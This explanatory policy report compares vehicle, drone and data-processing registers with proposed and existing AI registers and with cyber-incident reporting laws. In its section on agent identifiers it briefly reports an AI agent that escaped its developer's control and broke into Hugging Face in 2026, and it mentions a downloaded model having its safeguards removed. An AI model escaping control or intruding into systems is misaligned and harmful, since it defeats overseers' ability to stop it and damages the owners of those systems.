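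Better addresses solve only part of the problem, because many owners receive the letter and ignore it. In a 2018 survey, 40 per cent of owners gave inconvenience as their main reason for not getting the repair. NHTSA found that letters from state motor-vehicle departments led to repair rates two to three times as high as those from manufacturers' letters alone, which it attributes to owners' trust in the departments. In a federal programme, four states notified owners of 9.5 million open recalls when they registered their cars, and nearly 2 million repairs followed, though some of those owners would have gone to a dealer anyway.

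Other countries use registration to compel repairs. Germany can withdraw the registration of a car whose owner ignores a recall. Australia temporarily refused to register unrepaired cars with Takata airbags, which could explode and throw metal fragments at the driver. It completed 99.9 per cent of the recall. NHTSA attributes this to the registration ban, although publicity about such a frightening defect probably helped.

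US regulators cannot force owners to have a recalled car repaired. A 2015 bill in Congress would have made repair a condition of renewing registration, but it did not pass. California refuses to renew the registration of cars with unrepaired emissions recalls, but this rule does not cover safety recalls, such as those for faulty airbags. NHTSA warns that refusing to register any car with an unrepaired recall would fall hardest on poorer households, which more often own older cars and may have no other way to get to work.

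### The US drone register

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airspace, started registering hobbyists' drones in December 2015. The rule covered drones weighing between 0.55 and 55 pounds (about 250 grams to 25 kilograms). Registration cost $5, and each hobbyist received one number to put on every drone they owned, according to The Robot Report. About 760,000 hobbyists registered before a court stopped the scheme, according to *That Won't Fly* by the law firm Kelley Drye.

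John Taylor, a hobbyist from the Washington area, had sued the FAA over the registration rule. A 2012 statute provided that the FAA "may not promulgate any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft", according to *Taylor v. Huerta* (2017), a summary by the legal publisher Justia. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the registration rule violated this ban. In the court's opinion, *John Taylor v. Michael Huerta*, Kavanaugh (2017) acknowledged that safety incidents had increased as drones became popular, but concluded that only Congress could lift the ban.

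Congress restored the rules in less than seven months. The annual defence act of December 2017 stated that they "shall be restored to effect", as quoted by Rupprecht Law, an aviation law practice. The case shows that a register needs a secure legal basis, but it is not evidence for or against the register's usefulness because the court did not consider that question.

The FAA's *Drones by the Numbers* (2025) lists 837,513 registrations as of November 2025: 453,635 commercial, 371,334 recreational and 12,544 on paper. The FAA calls this the total of "drones registered", but a business registers each drone separately, while a hobbyist registers once for any number of drones. The number of drones therefore can't be worked out from the total.

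Even the commercial figures are hard to interpret. In 2025 the FAA forecast that the commercial drone fleet would exceed 1 million by the end of the year, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026), which audits federal agencies for Congress. But the register held only about 424,000 active commercial drones at the end of 2025, according to a later FAA forecast cited in Unmanned Airspace's *FAA reports lower drone commercial registrations but stronger forecast growth*.

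The FAA had recorded about 1.07 million commercial registrations over the years, so the forecast of 1 million probably included many that had since expired or that owners had cancelled. The 600,000 drones that make up the difference were therefore not necessarily flying illegally. Some have crashed, some are in storage and some may still be flying, but the register does not show which.

### Weight thresholds and the EU's alternative

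Hobbyists do not have to register a drone that weighs 0.55 pounds or less. The exemption spares toy owners needless registration, but a drone just under the limit can still be dangerous. In February 2024, a DJI Mini 3 weighing about 249 grams hit the Salesforce Tower in Indianapolis and fell about 658 feet to the ground, reaching about 66 miles per hour. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study for the FAA by a university research alliance, reconstructed the crash from the drone's radio signal. If the owner was flying for fun, the law did not require registration.

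Since the end of 2020, an EU regulation has required people who fly ordinary drones to register themselves once and put their operator number on each drone. Only drones whose design needs official certification, such as those meant to carry passengers, have their own entries in a register.

The EU's registration threshold is also 250 grams, but operators of lighter drones must register if the drone has a camera or another sensor that can capture personal data, unless it is legally a toy. A holidaymaker with a 249-gram camera drone would therefore have to register in France but not in Florida. The American exemption depends on weight and recreational use, while the European rule also takes privacy into account.

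The EU's approach is enough for most police work, because the police want to find the person. It is less useful when a product is defective. If the batteries of one model began to catch fire, a list of operators would not show who owned that model. The US commercial register, which has an entry for each drone, could support something closer to a car recall.

### Remote ID

Police on the ground cannot read the number on the side of a flying drone as they would a car's number plate. The FAA has therefore required most drones that need registration to broadcast an identifier, known as Remote ID, since September 2023, although it did not impose penalties until March 2024. Newer drones have the equipment built in, and owners of older ones can attach a module. Drones without this equipment may fly only at approved sites, such as some model-flying fields.

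The drone sends its identifier, position, altitude and speed by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, and people nearby can receive the signal on a suitable phone. Built-in equipment also sends the position of the controls, while an add-on module sends the place where the drone took off. An officer who picks up the signal of a drone over a stadium can therefore often find the pilot without consulting the register. The officer must ask the FAA for the owner's name, because the FAA keeps the register confidential to protect owners' privacy.

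GAO's *Drones* (2024) found that this second step hardly worked. The state, local and tribal police forces it contacted knew little about Remote ID or how to use it. An officer who wanted a name had to ask one of 25 FAA agents, who covered the whole country and also worked on matters such as drug smuggling by air. The agents usually replied within 48 hours, but most of the drone flights that ASSURE recorded lasted less than 35 minutes. All seven law enforcement agencies that discussed the delay with GAO said they needed the information in real time. They were not a representative sample, but two days would probably be too slow for any police force dealing with a drone over a crowd.

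Access to the data has since improved. GAO records that by January 2026 the FAA had built an interface through which authorised users can retrieve registration data. In March, more than ten years after the first registrations, the FAA showed state and local police an application that displays the data for drones flying nearby. The Department of Homeland Security had expected to finish planning its own application by August 2025, but GAO still lists that recommendation as open.

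Remote ID also has a short range. According to ASSURE, receivers pick up the signal from about 10 miles away at most, and there is no national network of receivers. The FAA first proposed that drones also report their position over the internet, which would have let an authority follow them from anywhere. It dropped the idea after strong public opposition and technical difficulties.

The true rate of illegal flying is unknown, and the best available figures on non-compliance come from the register itself. In April 2025, about 208,000 of 415,000 commercial registrations (50 per cent) listed Remote ID equipment, as did about 139,000 of 456,000 recreational ones (31 per cent). The other owners did not necessarily break the law, because some fly only at approved sites, some no longer fly, and others may have bought a module without updating their entry. The figures also omit people who never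 registered, who are probably the least likely to have bought the equipment.

The signals have at least been useful to researchers. ASSURE placed receivers in Indiana and Florida and found that about 14 per cent of the recorded activity was above 400 feet, the general legal limit. Some of those flights may have been lawful, since commercial pilots are allowed to fly higher near tall buildings. The FAA can still use such data to learn where drones come close to aircraft, without waiting for drone accident reports, which are required separately.

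### The register that Europe gave up

Before 2018, most organisations in the EU had to notify a data-protection authority before processing personal data by computer. Under Directive 95/46, the 1995 data-protection law, an organisation had to give its name and address, its purposes, the kinds of people and data involved, who would receive the data, whether any would leave the EU, and a general description of its security measures. The authority put everything except the security measures in a public register.

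A small hotel might have had to file a form covering guest bookings, staff pay and the cameras in the lobby. The authority could have guessed most of what the form contained. Countries could exempt routine processing, or organisations that appointed an independent data-protection official, but they used these options differently, so a company operating in ten countries could face ten sets of rules for the same customer database.

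The GDPR abolished the duty to notify when it took effect in May 2018. Recital 89, part of the law's explanatory preamble, says that notification caused administrative and financial burdens but "did not in all cases contribute to improving the protection of personal data". It calls instead for procedures that focus on high-risk processing. When the European Commission proposed the change in 2012, it estimated that ending notification would save businesses about €130 million a year.

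Two duties took its place. Under Article 30, organisations must keep an internal record with much the same contents as the old notification and show it to the authority on request. The GDPR as adopted excused those with fewer than 250 employees, but only if their processing was occasional, was unlikely to put people at risk and involved no sensitive data such as health records. Few employers qualify, because even a monthly payroll is regular processing.

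Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, such as large-scale camera monitoring of a public square. The organisation describes what it plans to do, explains why it is necessary, assesses the risks and says how it will reduce them. If a high risk would remain, Article 36 requires the organisation to consult the authority before starting. The authority then normally has up to eight weeks to give written advice, and it can forbid the processing.

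An internal record can be more useful than an old notification to an authority investigating a complaint, because the record should be current and the authority reads it only when it has a reason to. The impact assessment also makes an organisation think about its most dangerous projects, which filling in a notification form about payroll did not do.

The public lost more. A journalist could once look up which companies in a country said they were selling personal data. The GDPR gives outsiders no right to see Article 30 records, and organisations do not have to publish their impact assessments. People still have their right of access, but they can only use it if they know that the organisation exists. This is a serious obstacle with data brokers, which trade in information about people who have never dealt with them.

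Authorities also no longer have a list they can use to choose organisations for inspection or to calculate what share of an industry has reported a breach. They depend on each organisation to judge its own risk correctly. A company that wrongly decides its processing is low-risk will skip the assessment, and the authority may never find out. New York's hiring law has the same weakness.

### Why the car register lasted

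The table compares the three registers on the five conditions.

| Condition | Cars | US drones | Data processing under the 1995 directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countable object | Each car | Each commercial drone, but only the owners of recreational ones | None: organisations could divide their processing in different ways |
| Durable identifier | VIN | Registration number, and the identifier sent by Remote ID | None for the processing itself |
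| Responsible person | Registered owner | Registered owner | The organisation |
| Moment of checking | Registration, renewal and police stops | Police checks, now easier with Remote ID | The first filing, with few checks afterwards |
| Later use | Recalls, insurance and fines | Finding the owner | Public inspection and occasional investigations |

Identification explains much of the difference between registering cars and registering data processing. Anyone can see that a car has no plate, but nobody outside a company could see that it had failed to register its customer database. An entry could also become false without anyone noticing. If a supermarket registered a loyalty scheme "for marketing" and later began predicting which customers were pregnant, its entry would look the same. A repainted car keeps its VIN, but nothing similar linked an entry to what a company's computers were doing.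 The same difficulty will arise with AI models that developers keep retraining.

The recipients also differed in how easily they could handle more entries. A recall letter goes to one owner about one repair, so a bigger register only means more letters, which a machine can print. But a trained person needs hours or days to judge whether a company's use of data is fair, so every new notification left the authority less time for each one. Recital 89 addresses this problem by limiting attention to cases where the risk is high.

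The drone register lies between the two. Its entries refer to real people and, in the commercial part, to real machines, but for most of its existence the police could not use them quickly. Remote ID and the new interface have addressed that weakness without changing the information owners must provide.

Britain's experience suggests that a register's later use can have little to do with its original purpose. Under the old law, organisations paid a fee, usually £35 a year, when they notified the regulator, and the money funded its data-protection work. When notification ended, Britain kept a fee and a public list of the organisations that pay it, but dropped the descriptions of what they do with people's data.

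## Can AI systems be registered in the same way?

Authorities can register AI developers about as easily as car owners, because only a few companies train the largest models and each has an address. Registering the systems is harder because developers change their models constantly, hundreds of companies may build products on one model, and nobody can count the copies once a developer has published the weights. New York will register developers from January 2027, and the European Union will register high-risk systems from December 2027. China already registers AI services offered to the public and had 2,200 entries by the end of October 2026.

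### What one entry stands for

A car is one object with one registered owner, but an entry in an AI register could refer to the company that trained a model, the model itself, one version of it, a product that uses it, or a single running copy.

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue trains one very large model. It then fine-tunes the model, meaning it trains it further for narrower purposes, to make three versions for coding, customer service and office work. Two hundred businesses pay the developer for access, and each builds one product on the model. Sixty of the products are chatbots for the public, 20 rank job applicants and 10 convert CVs into a standard format for recruiters. The other 110 are internal tools for tasks such as summarising meetings. The developer also lets anyone download the weights of the coding version.

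The table shows how many entries this would produce if the developer and its customers did business in all the places concerned.

| Register | One entry stands for | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, or the federal FRONTIER bill | A developer | 1 |
| EU list of the most capable general-purpose models | A model | 1 |
| EU database of high-risk systems | A system with a listed purpose | 30 |
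| China's national filing of generative services | A service open to the public | 1 to 4 |
| China's local registration | A public application that calls a filed model | 60 |
| US and UK government inventories | One use by a public body | 0, as all the customers are private |
| National model registry (proposed) | A model | 1 to 4 |
| Identifiers for AI agents (proposed) | One running copy, such as a chat session | Possibly millions a day |

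The downloadable copy by itself adds nothing to any existing register, and the fine-tuned versions hardly appear in them. European Commission guidelines of July 2025 treat a developer's further training of its own model as part of that model's lifecycle, so the EU list would have one entry for all four.

American law requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report on its website for each new or substantially modified model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Releasing the weights is one of the bill's examples. The developer here might therefore publish anything from one report to five: one for the original model, up to three for the versions and one for the download. Anyone who wanted a list of models would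 have to collect these reports company by company, as researchers did with New York City's hiring audits.

Whether it is most useful to register companies, products or running copies depends on who needs the register. An official who has to reach a company at night needs one reliable contact. A rejected job applicant wants to know which product ranked her, and a bank under attack from an automated agent wants to know who is running that copy.

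### Registers of developers

New York will require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks and insurers. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, these developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file.

The statement gives the company's names, its head office, its New York offices and three contact people. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more, or who did so in the past five years. A publicly traded one has to list only owners of 50 per cent or more. Few listed companies have such an owner, so a developer will usually tell the office less about its owners after it goes public. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes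 materially or the model changes hands.

Large developers pay the full cost of administering the RAISE Act, in shares that the department sets. A developer that fails to file or to correct false information can owe $1,000 a day plus any unpaid share, so it doesn't avoid the fee by staying unregistered. Over a year, the daily penalty comes to $365,000, or 0.07 per cent of $500 million, the revenue threshold for a large developer. New York's Attorney General can separately seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

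A failure to file is easy to prove, and Vivek Mohan of the law firm Gibson Dunn, interviewed for the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, thought the department would vigorously enforce the duties to file and pay. He was less sure how it would treat vaguer standards.

The 200 business customers in the example would file nothing, because companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

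The FRONTIER bill copies most of New York's wording but requires yearly renewal and sets the penalty at $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. The US Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance. Registration would begin a year after the bill became law. Only companies that pass both the revenue threshold and the AI-spending threshold would have to register, so a laboratory that spent $3 billion of its investors' money and sold nothing would have to report incidents but not register.

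Neither New York nor the federal bill requires the statement to name any models. Both would publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. Like Europe's drone register, the list would show who is responsible but not what they operate. People who follow the industry will already know the names, but the authority would gain a contact who has to answer its questions and a record of private owners that outsiders often cannot get.

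### The EU's database of high-risk systems

The EU AI Act takes the opposite approach and registers systems by purpose. Before selling a system for a listed purpose, such as ranking job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, the developer of the finished system must register itself and the system in the European Commission's database. In the example, the 20 businesses that built ranking software would register, but the company that trained the underlying model would not.

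Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended Act, lists what goes into an entry: the system's trade name and purpose, a short description of the data it uses and how it works, the countries where it is available, and whether the developer has withdrawn or recalled it. The developer also uploads the instructions for use and a declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements. Most of the database will be public and machine-readable, so a researcher could quickly download every entry on hiring software.

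Each public authority that uses a high-risk system must add its own entry, linked to the developer's. The entry summarises the authority's assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights. Private employers do not register their use. A job applicant rejected by a council could therefore learn from the database that the council uses ranking software, but one rejected by a supermarket would find only a list of products the supermarket might have bought.

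Two groups of systems are missing from the public part. Countries register systems for critical infrastructure, such as power grids, at national level. Systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Entries in that section are shorter and don't describe how the system works. Secrecy can protect investigations, but it also prevents asylum seekers from looking up the software used to assess them.

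A developer can also decide that its system is harmless despite having a listed purpose. The Act allows this if, for example, the system performs only a narrow procedural task, such as putting CVs into a standard format. The developer must still register the system, which is why the example produces 30 entries instead of 20. In the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed abolishing this duty, but Parliament and the Council of member states restored it, according to the legal briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

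The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shortened the registration form for these systems, even though it calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". It removed the list of countries where the system is on sale and, more importantly, the short summary of why the developer considers the system harmless. The public will see which exemption a developer has claimed but not the developer's reasons. An authority can still demand the full assessment, which the developer has to write before selling the system.

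The database will also fill slowly. The relevant start date in the Omnibus is December 2027, since the later one covers AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts, which do not go into this database. Systems already on the market by December 2027 come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A hiring product that went on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay out of the database for years. A vehicle register that exempted every car already on the road would fill slowly too, and software may go without a major redesign for as long as a car stays in use.

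### China's filing numbers

China has the largest working register of AI services. It began with recommendation algorithms, which companies have had to file with the internet regulator since March 2022 if the algorithms can influence public opinion or mobilise people. In January 2023 China extended the requirement to tools that generate text, voices, images and virtual characters, according to 解, 任 and 周 (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a guide to Chinese AI rules.

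A chatbot needs a second filing as a generative AI service, and Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call this "dual filing" in *Cybersecurity 2026*. The developer files the algorithm with the central regulator and the service with its provincial office. A company whose application only calls a model someone else has filed goes through a simpler local registration.

The regulator publishes the totals about every two months. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 filed services and 435 registered applications at the end of 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications by 31 October 2026.

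Applications are now growing faster than services, although Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records that only 46 applications completed registration in January and February 2026, compared with 224 in September and October. The simpler procedure for applications probably helps local offices keep up, because they do not have to re-examine the same model for each application.

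An application on the market must show the name of the model it uses and the filing or registration number, either prominently or on its product page. This is the closest thing AI has to a number plate, since users can check the number against the published list and anyone can see if it is missing. Three of the 133 services added in September and October run on mobile phones. In such cases the entry covers the service, so the phones do not need separate entries.

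Although the procedure is called "filing", regulators test a service before accepting it, and they check whether it refuses politically forbidden questions. The scheme works partly as a licence and partly as censorship. Its growth shows that an authority can process more than a thousand services and give them numbers that users can check, but it is not evidence that registered services are safer. A democracy that copied the numbering would have no reason to copy the political tests.

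### Governments' lists of their own AI

Governments should find it easiest to register their own AI systems, since they can order officials to do it, but the record of the United States and Britain suggests that an order is not enough.

US federal agencies have had to list their uses of AI every year under an executive order of December 2020, which Congress later backed with a statute. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. GAO reported in December 2023 that 20 of 23 agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses, but it found missing or inaccurate information in 15 of the 20 lists. Some agencies had listed software that turned out not to be AI. The 2024 inventory, as first published, listed more than 1,700 uses at 37 agencies. The agencies considered 227 of these uses likely to affect people's rights or safety. Some of the increase must come from better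 reporting, so the two totals are a poor measure of how fast AI use grew.

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, created in 2021, is a template in which public bodies explain what a tool does, why they use it and how staff supervise it. The standard became mandatory for central government departments in February 2024, but in November the *Guardian* reported that none had registered a system since then. A batch of new records followed in December, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted 33 in total in January 2025.

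Nobody knows how many records were missing. The standard covers only tools that deal directly with the public or have a significant influence on decisions about people, so a department need not record software that sorts its own email. But a 2023 National Audit Office survey had already found AI in use at 32 of the 87 public bodies that answered. In both countries, officials had little to lose by delaying the form, because departments could keep using software they had not recorded, unlike drivers, who risk a fine on every trip without a plate.

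### Registering models and agents

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser, Cheng and Hadfield, 2024) proposes a national register of frontier models, modelled on those in other high-impact industries. Developers would tell the government about each model's architecture and size, the computing power and data used to train it, and the results of safety evaluations. The government would keep sensitive details confidential.

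The proposal's most useful idea is to have customers check that a model is registered. Other companies could use only registered models, so a bank or a cloud company would look for a model's entry before adopting it. Fines would be a backup. In the example, an unregistered developer would risk losing 200 customers, which would hurt it far more than New York's fine of $1,000 a day. The government would still have to decide when a fine-tuned version counts as a new model, and each customer would need to know which version it was getting.

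*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt, Wills and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers for running copies of AI systems. An AI agent, a system that acts for its user by sending messages or making purchases, would have an identifier for each session. The identifier would link to information such as who operates the agent, what safety certificates it has and whom to contact if it malfunctions.

Suppose a travel company's AI agent starts cancelling hotel bookings by mistake at three in the morning. If the agent had an identifier, a hotel could use it to find the company's emergency contact and ask them to stop the agent. Otherwise, the hotel might see only requests from a rented server.

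The hotel, bank or website would check the agent's identifier at the moment of contact, and an investigator could use it later, much as with Remote ID for drones. A slow lookup would do even more damage than it does with drones, because an agent can cancel a thousand bookings in a minute. The lookup would therefore have to return the operator's details automatically.

Honest operators would use identifiers, but criminals would leave them out or forge them. Digital signatures make forgery harder, and a bank could refuse payments from agents without a valid identifier. Chan and colleagues consider identifiers most worthwhile for consequential actions, such as making payments or contacting real people. Identifiers help less against an agent that has escaped its developer's control, like the one that broke into Hugging Face in 2026. An identifier would survive an escape only if equipment outside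 the agent's reach attached it to everything the agent sent.

### Copies, versions and hidden models

Open-weight models are the hardest case for any register. If a student downloads the coding version in the example, removes its safeguards and runs it on a computer at home, no authority knows the copy exists. A register can still cover more visible uses. In China, a company that offered the downloaded model to the public would have to file or register its service. Under the model registry, a cloud company could refuse to host an unregistered model. It could recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short code calculated from the file, but changing a single weight would change the hash.

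None of this stops the student. The last useful moment to act against private misuse is the release, when one identifiable company still controls the weights. The FRONTIER bill sensibly lists the release of weights among the changes that can require a new risk assessment and a public report.

Frequent updates need not prevent registration, because an authority can register something that changes slowly, such as the developer or the purpose of a product. Software that ranks applicants still has that purpose after the model behind it changes. A developer that runs a model on its own servers also doesn't need a list of addresses for a recall, since it can replace the model for all its customers overnight. After an incident, an investigator needs to know the exact version that was running when the harm occurred. The developer can record this in a dated internal log, like the records that companies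 keep under the GDPR.

Registers that depend on a sale or public launch, such as the EU database and China's filing, omit models that a developer uses only internally. The EU's list of general-purpose models starts earlier, because a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach the computing threshold. This requirement may not cover a model the developer never intends to offer in Europe, since the Act mainly regulates what companies put on the European market.

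New York's law and the FRONTIER bill cover developing and operating a model as well as deploying one, so a company cannot avoid registering by keeping its models in-house. But its entry in the register would not reveal that an internal model exists. The authority would have to learn that from the confidential summaries of risks from internal use that both require. These are normally due every three months, so a developer could train a model and use it widely between two summaries.

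Self-classification may keep more systems out of the EU database than secrecy does. A company that claims an exemption still leaves an entry. Under the Act, authorities can use the database to choose which claims to check, and they can fine a company that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. But a company that decides its product has no listed purpose registers nothing. The maker of the CV software might call it a tool for managing documents, and an outsider could not tell whether that was an honest judgment or an evasion. Employers in New York City made the same kind of decision under the hiring law, with the same result. An authority could find such products by searching shops and advertisements for software that recruiters use and comparing the results with the database.

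Security is a good reason to keep part of a register confidential, but a weak reason to have no register. A developer's name and office address are of little use to a hacker. The names of its emergency contacts are more sensitive, because a criminal could impersonate an official and ask them for information. Both New York and the FRONTIER bill keep contact details off the public list. The confidential part carries the greater risk, because a government file with the architecture, training methods and test results of every leading model would attract foreign spies, who could steal it from one office instead of breaking into several companies. A model registry would therefore be safer if it held only what officials need to identify a model and reach its developer, and developers kept the technical files until an official had a reason to ask for them.

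## How do breach and cyber-attack reports work?

Laws on data breaches and cyber-attacks usually give a company 24 or 72 hours to tell an authority what it knows, and the company can send the details later. One attack on a large company can trigger several of these deadlines, starting at different times. The best-known study of American breach-notice laws found that they reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6 per cent. European authorities now receive more than 400 notices a day, but companies still report some breaches late or never.

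### One attack and its deadlines

Suppose an American electricity company is listed on the New York Stock Exchange, has its European head office in Brussels and sells a smart thermostat across Europe. At 9 a.m. on Monday, an alarm shows unusual traffic leaving a server. At 3 p.m., engineers confirm that an intruder has copied the names, addresses and bank details of 300,000 customers. Minutes later, the billing system locks and a ransom demand appears.

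On Tuesday at 11 a.m. the engineers find that the intruder got in through an unknown flaw in the thermostat's software. The company pays the ransom on Wednesday at 10 a.m. On Friday its managers conclude that the attack matters to investors.

| Report | What starts the clock | Due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 early warning | Learning of a significant incident (Monday, 3 p.m.) | Tuesday, 3 p.m. | National cyber-security team |
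| Cyber Resilience Act early warning | Learning that someone has exploited the flaw (Tuesday, 11 a.m.) | Wednesday, 11 a.m. | National cyber-security team and the EU agency ENISA |
| CIRCIA ransom report (not yet in force) | Paying (Wednesday, 10 a.m.) | Thursday, 10 a.m. | US agency CISA |
| GDPR Article 33 notice | Learning of the breach (Monday, 3 p.m.) | Thursday, 3 p.m. | Data-protection authority |
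| NIS2 notification | Learning of a significant incident (Monday, 3 p.m.) | Thursday, 3 p.m. | National cyber-security team |
| CIRCIA incident report (not yet in force) | Reasonably believing that the incident occurred (Monday, 3 p.m.) | Thursday, 3 p.m. | CISA |
| Cyber Resilience Act notification | Learning that someone has exploited the flaw (Tuesday, 11 a.m.) | Friday, 11 a.m. | National cyber-security team and ENISA |
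| GDPR Article 34 notice | A likely high risk to customers | Without undue delay | The customers |
| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Judging the incident material (Friday) | Thursday of the next week | SEC and the public |

The alarm at 9 a.m. doesn't start the GDPR's reporting deadline, because a faulty backup could have caused it. Guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, say a company is aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. The company may investigate briefly first, but the guidelines also expect it to have ways of detecting breaches, so it can't delay awareness by leaving its logs unread.

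Article 33 of the GDPR requires a company to notify the data protection authority of a breach unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The company would usually not have to report a lost laptop if its data were encrypted and the key was safe. The notice describes the breach, the approximate number of people affected, the likely consequences and the company's response. The company can send missing details in stages, and must give reasons if the first notice is late. If a contractor holds the data, the contractor must alert the company without undue delay.

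Article 34 sets a higher threshold, requiring the company to tell customers directly if the breach is likely to put them at high risk, as stolen bank details probably would. The company can skip this step if encryption makes the data useless to the thief or if it has since removed the high risk. The authority may open an investigation, order the company to inform customers anyway, or fine it up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover for failing to notify.

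The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main law on the security of important services, covers mostly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health. An incident is significant if it has caused or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to other people. The early warning needs only a few facts, including whether the organisation suspects a crime and whether other countries could be affected. The national team should reply within 24 hours if possible, and can offer technical help. The organisation must send a final report within a month of the 72-hour notification.

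The American securities rule is meant to inform investors. Since December 2023, Item 1.05 of Form 8-K has required listed companies to disclose a cyber-security incident within four business days of judging it material. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and companies must make that judgment without unreasonable delay. The filing describes the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect, and appears at once in a public database. The SEC can question or penalise a misleading filing, but it does not help companies repair their systems. The US Attorney General can delay publication if it would endanger national security or public safety.

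A duty to disclose attacks publicly within days gives extortionists another threat to use against their victims. In November 2023, before the SEC's disclosure rule took effect, the ransomware gang AlphV complained to the SEC that the software company MeridianLink had not disclosed the gang's attack on it.

### The unfinished American infrastructure law

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law in March 2022. Until then the federal government had relied mostly on voluntary reports. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) links the change to the attacks on the software maker SolarWinds and the fuel company Colonial Pipeline. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) describes a wider American shift in cyber-security from standards and other soft law to mandatory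 reports.

The duty does not yet bind private companies, because it depends on a pending rule from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The agency published a draft in April 2024, missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and sent the final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The review was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

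*US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) explains that the draft would cover about 316,000 organisations, including most larger companies in 16 sectors and some hospitals, communications providers and defence contractors of any size. They would have to keep logs and other evidence for two years. CISA could subpoena information and refer a company that refused to the Justice Department.

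CISA would use the reports mainly to warn others. An attacker who breaks into one electricity company with a new technique will often try it on the next, and a report within three days may arrive before the second attempt. In November CISA changed its existing form so that organizations describe an attacker's methods in a standard vocabulary, which makes it easier to spot the same campaign in several reports. CISA needs analysts to do this work, but it was short of staff in September (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*).

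### Reporting a flaw instead of an attack

The thermostat in the example also falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with software or a network connection. Since 11 September 2026, the Act has separately required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect a product's security. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, such as a login page that accepts an empty password.

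A vulnerability can sit in a product for years without hurting anyone, so reporting it can prevent harm. The company's vulnerability report can protect thermostat owners whom nobody has attacked yet, whereas its breach notice to the authority describes what has already happened to 300,000 people. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, make the same distinction for AI, treating a flaw as a condition that can lead to an incident and an incident as an event that did or could have caused harm.

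Leaking a vulnerability report is also more dangerous, because attackers can use it as instructions until the manufacturer has a fix. Security researchers therefore usually tell the manufacturer privately and agree on a date for publication, often 90 days later.

The Cyber Resilience Act limits this danger by requiring reports only after an attack. *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) quotes the Act's definition, which requires "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw without the system owner's permission. A manufacturer whose own tester finds a flaw doesn't have to report it. Although the duty begins only after the first attack, the report may still come before most other victims are attacked.

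Dozens of security experts objected to this duty in a 2023 open letter, before the law passed. They warned that dozens of government bodies would learn of flaws before manufacturers could fix them, and that spies could steal the information or governments could use it for their own hacking. The final law partly addresses the objection. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the national team that receives a report normally passes it straight to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale, but may delay doing so in exceptional cases on security grounds.

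The final report on an exploited vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. For a severe incident, it is due a month after the 72-hour notification. Manufacturers file everything through one website run by ENISA, the EU's cyber-security agency. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, notes that for now companies have to type each notification into a web form, and that a notification sent to the wrong country's team may be invalid. The website will accept voluntary reports, including those of near misses, in a later phase.

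### Do breach notices protect people?

The best evidence comes from the United States, where states adopted breach-notice laws at different times after California's took effect in 2003. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) uses identity-theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 to compare changes in states that had passed a law with changes in states that had not yet done so. This comparison controls for fixed differences between states and for national trends that affected them all.

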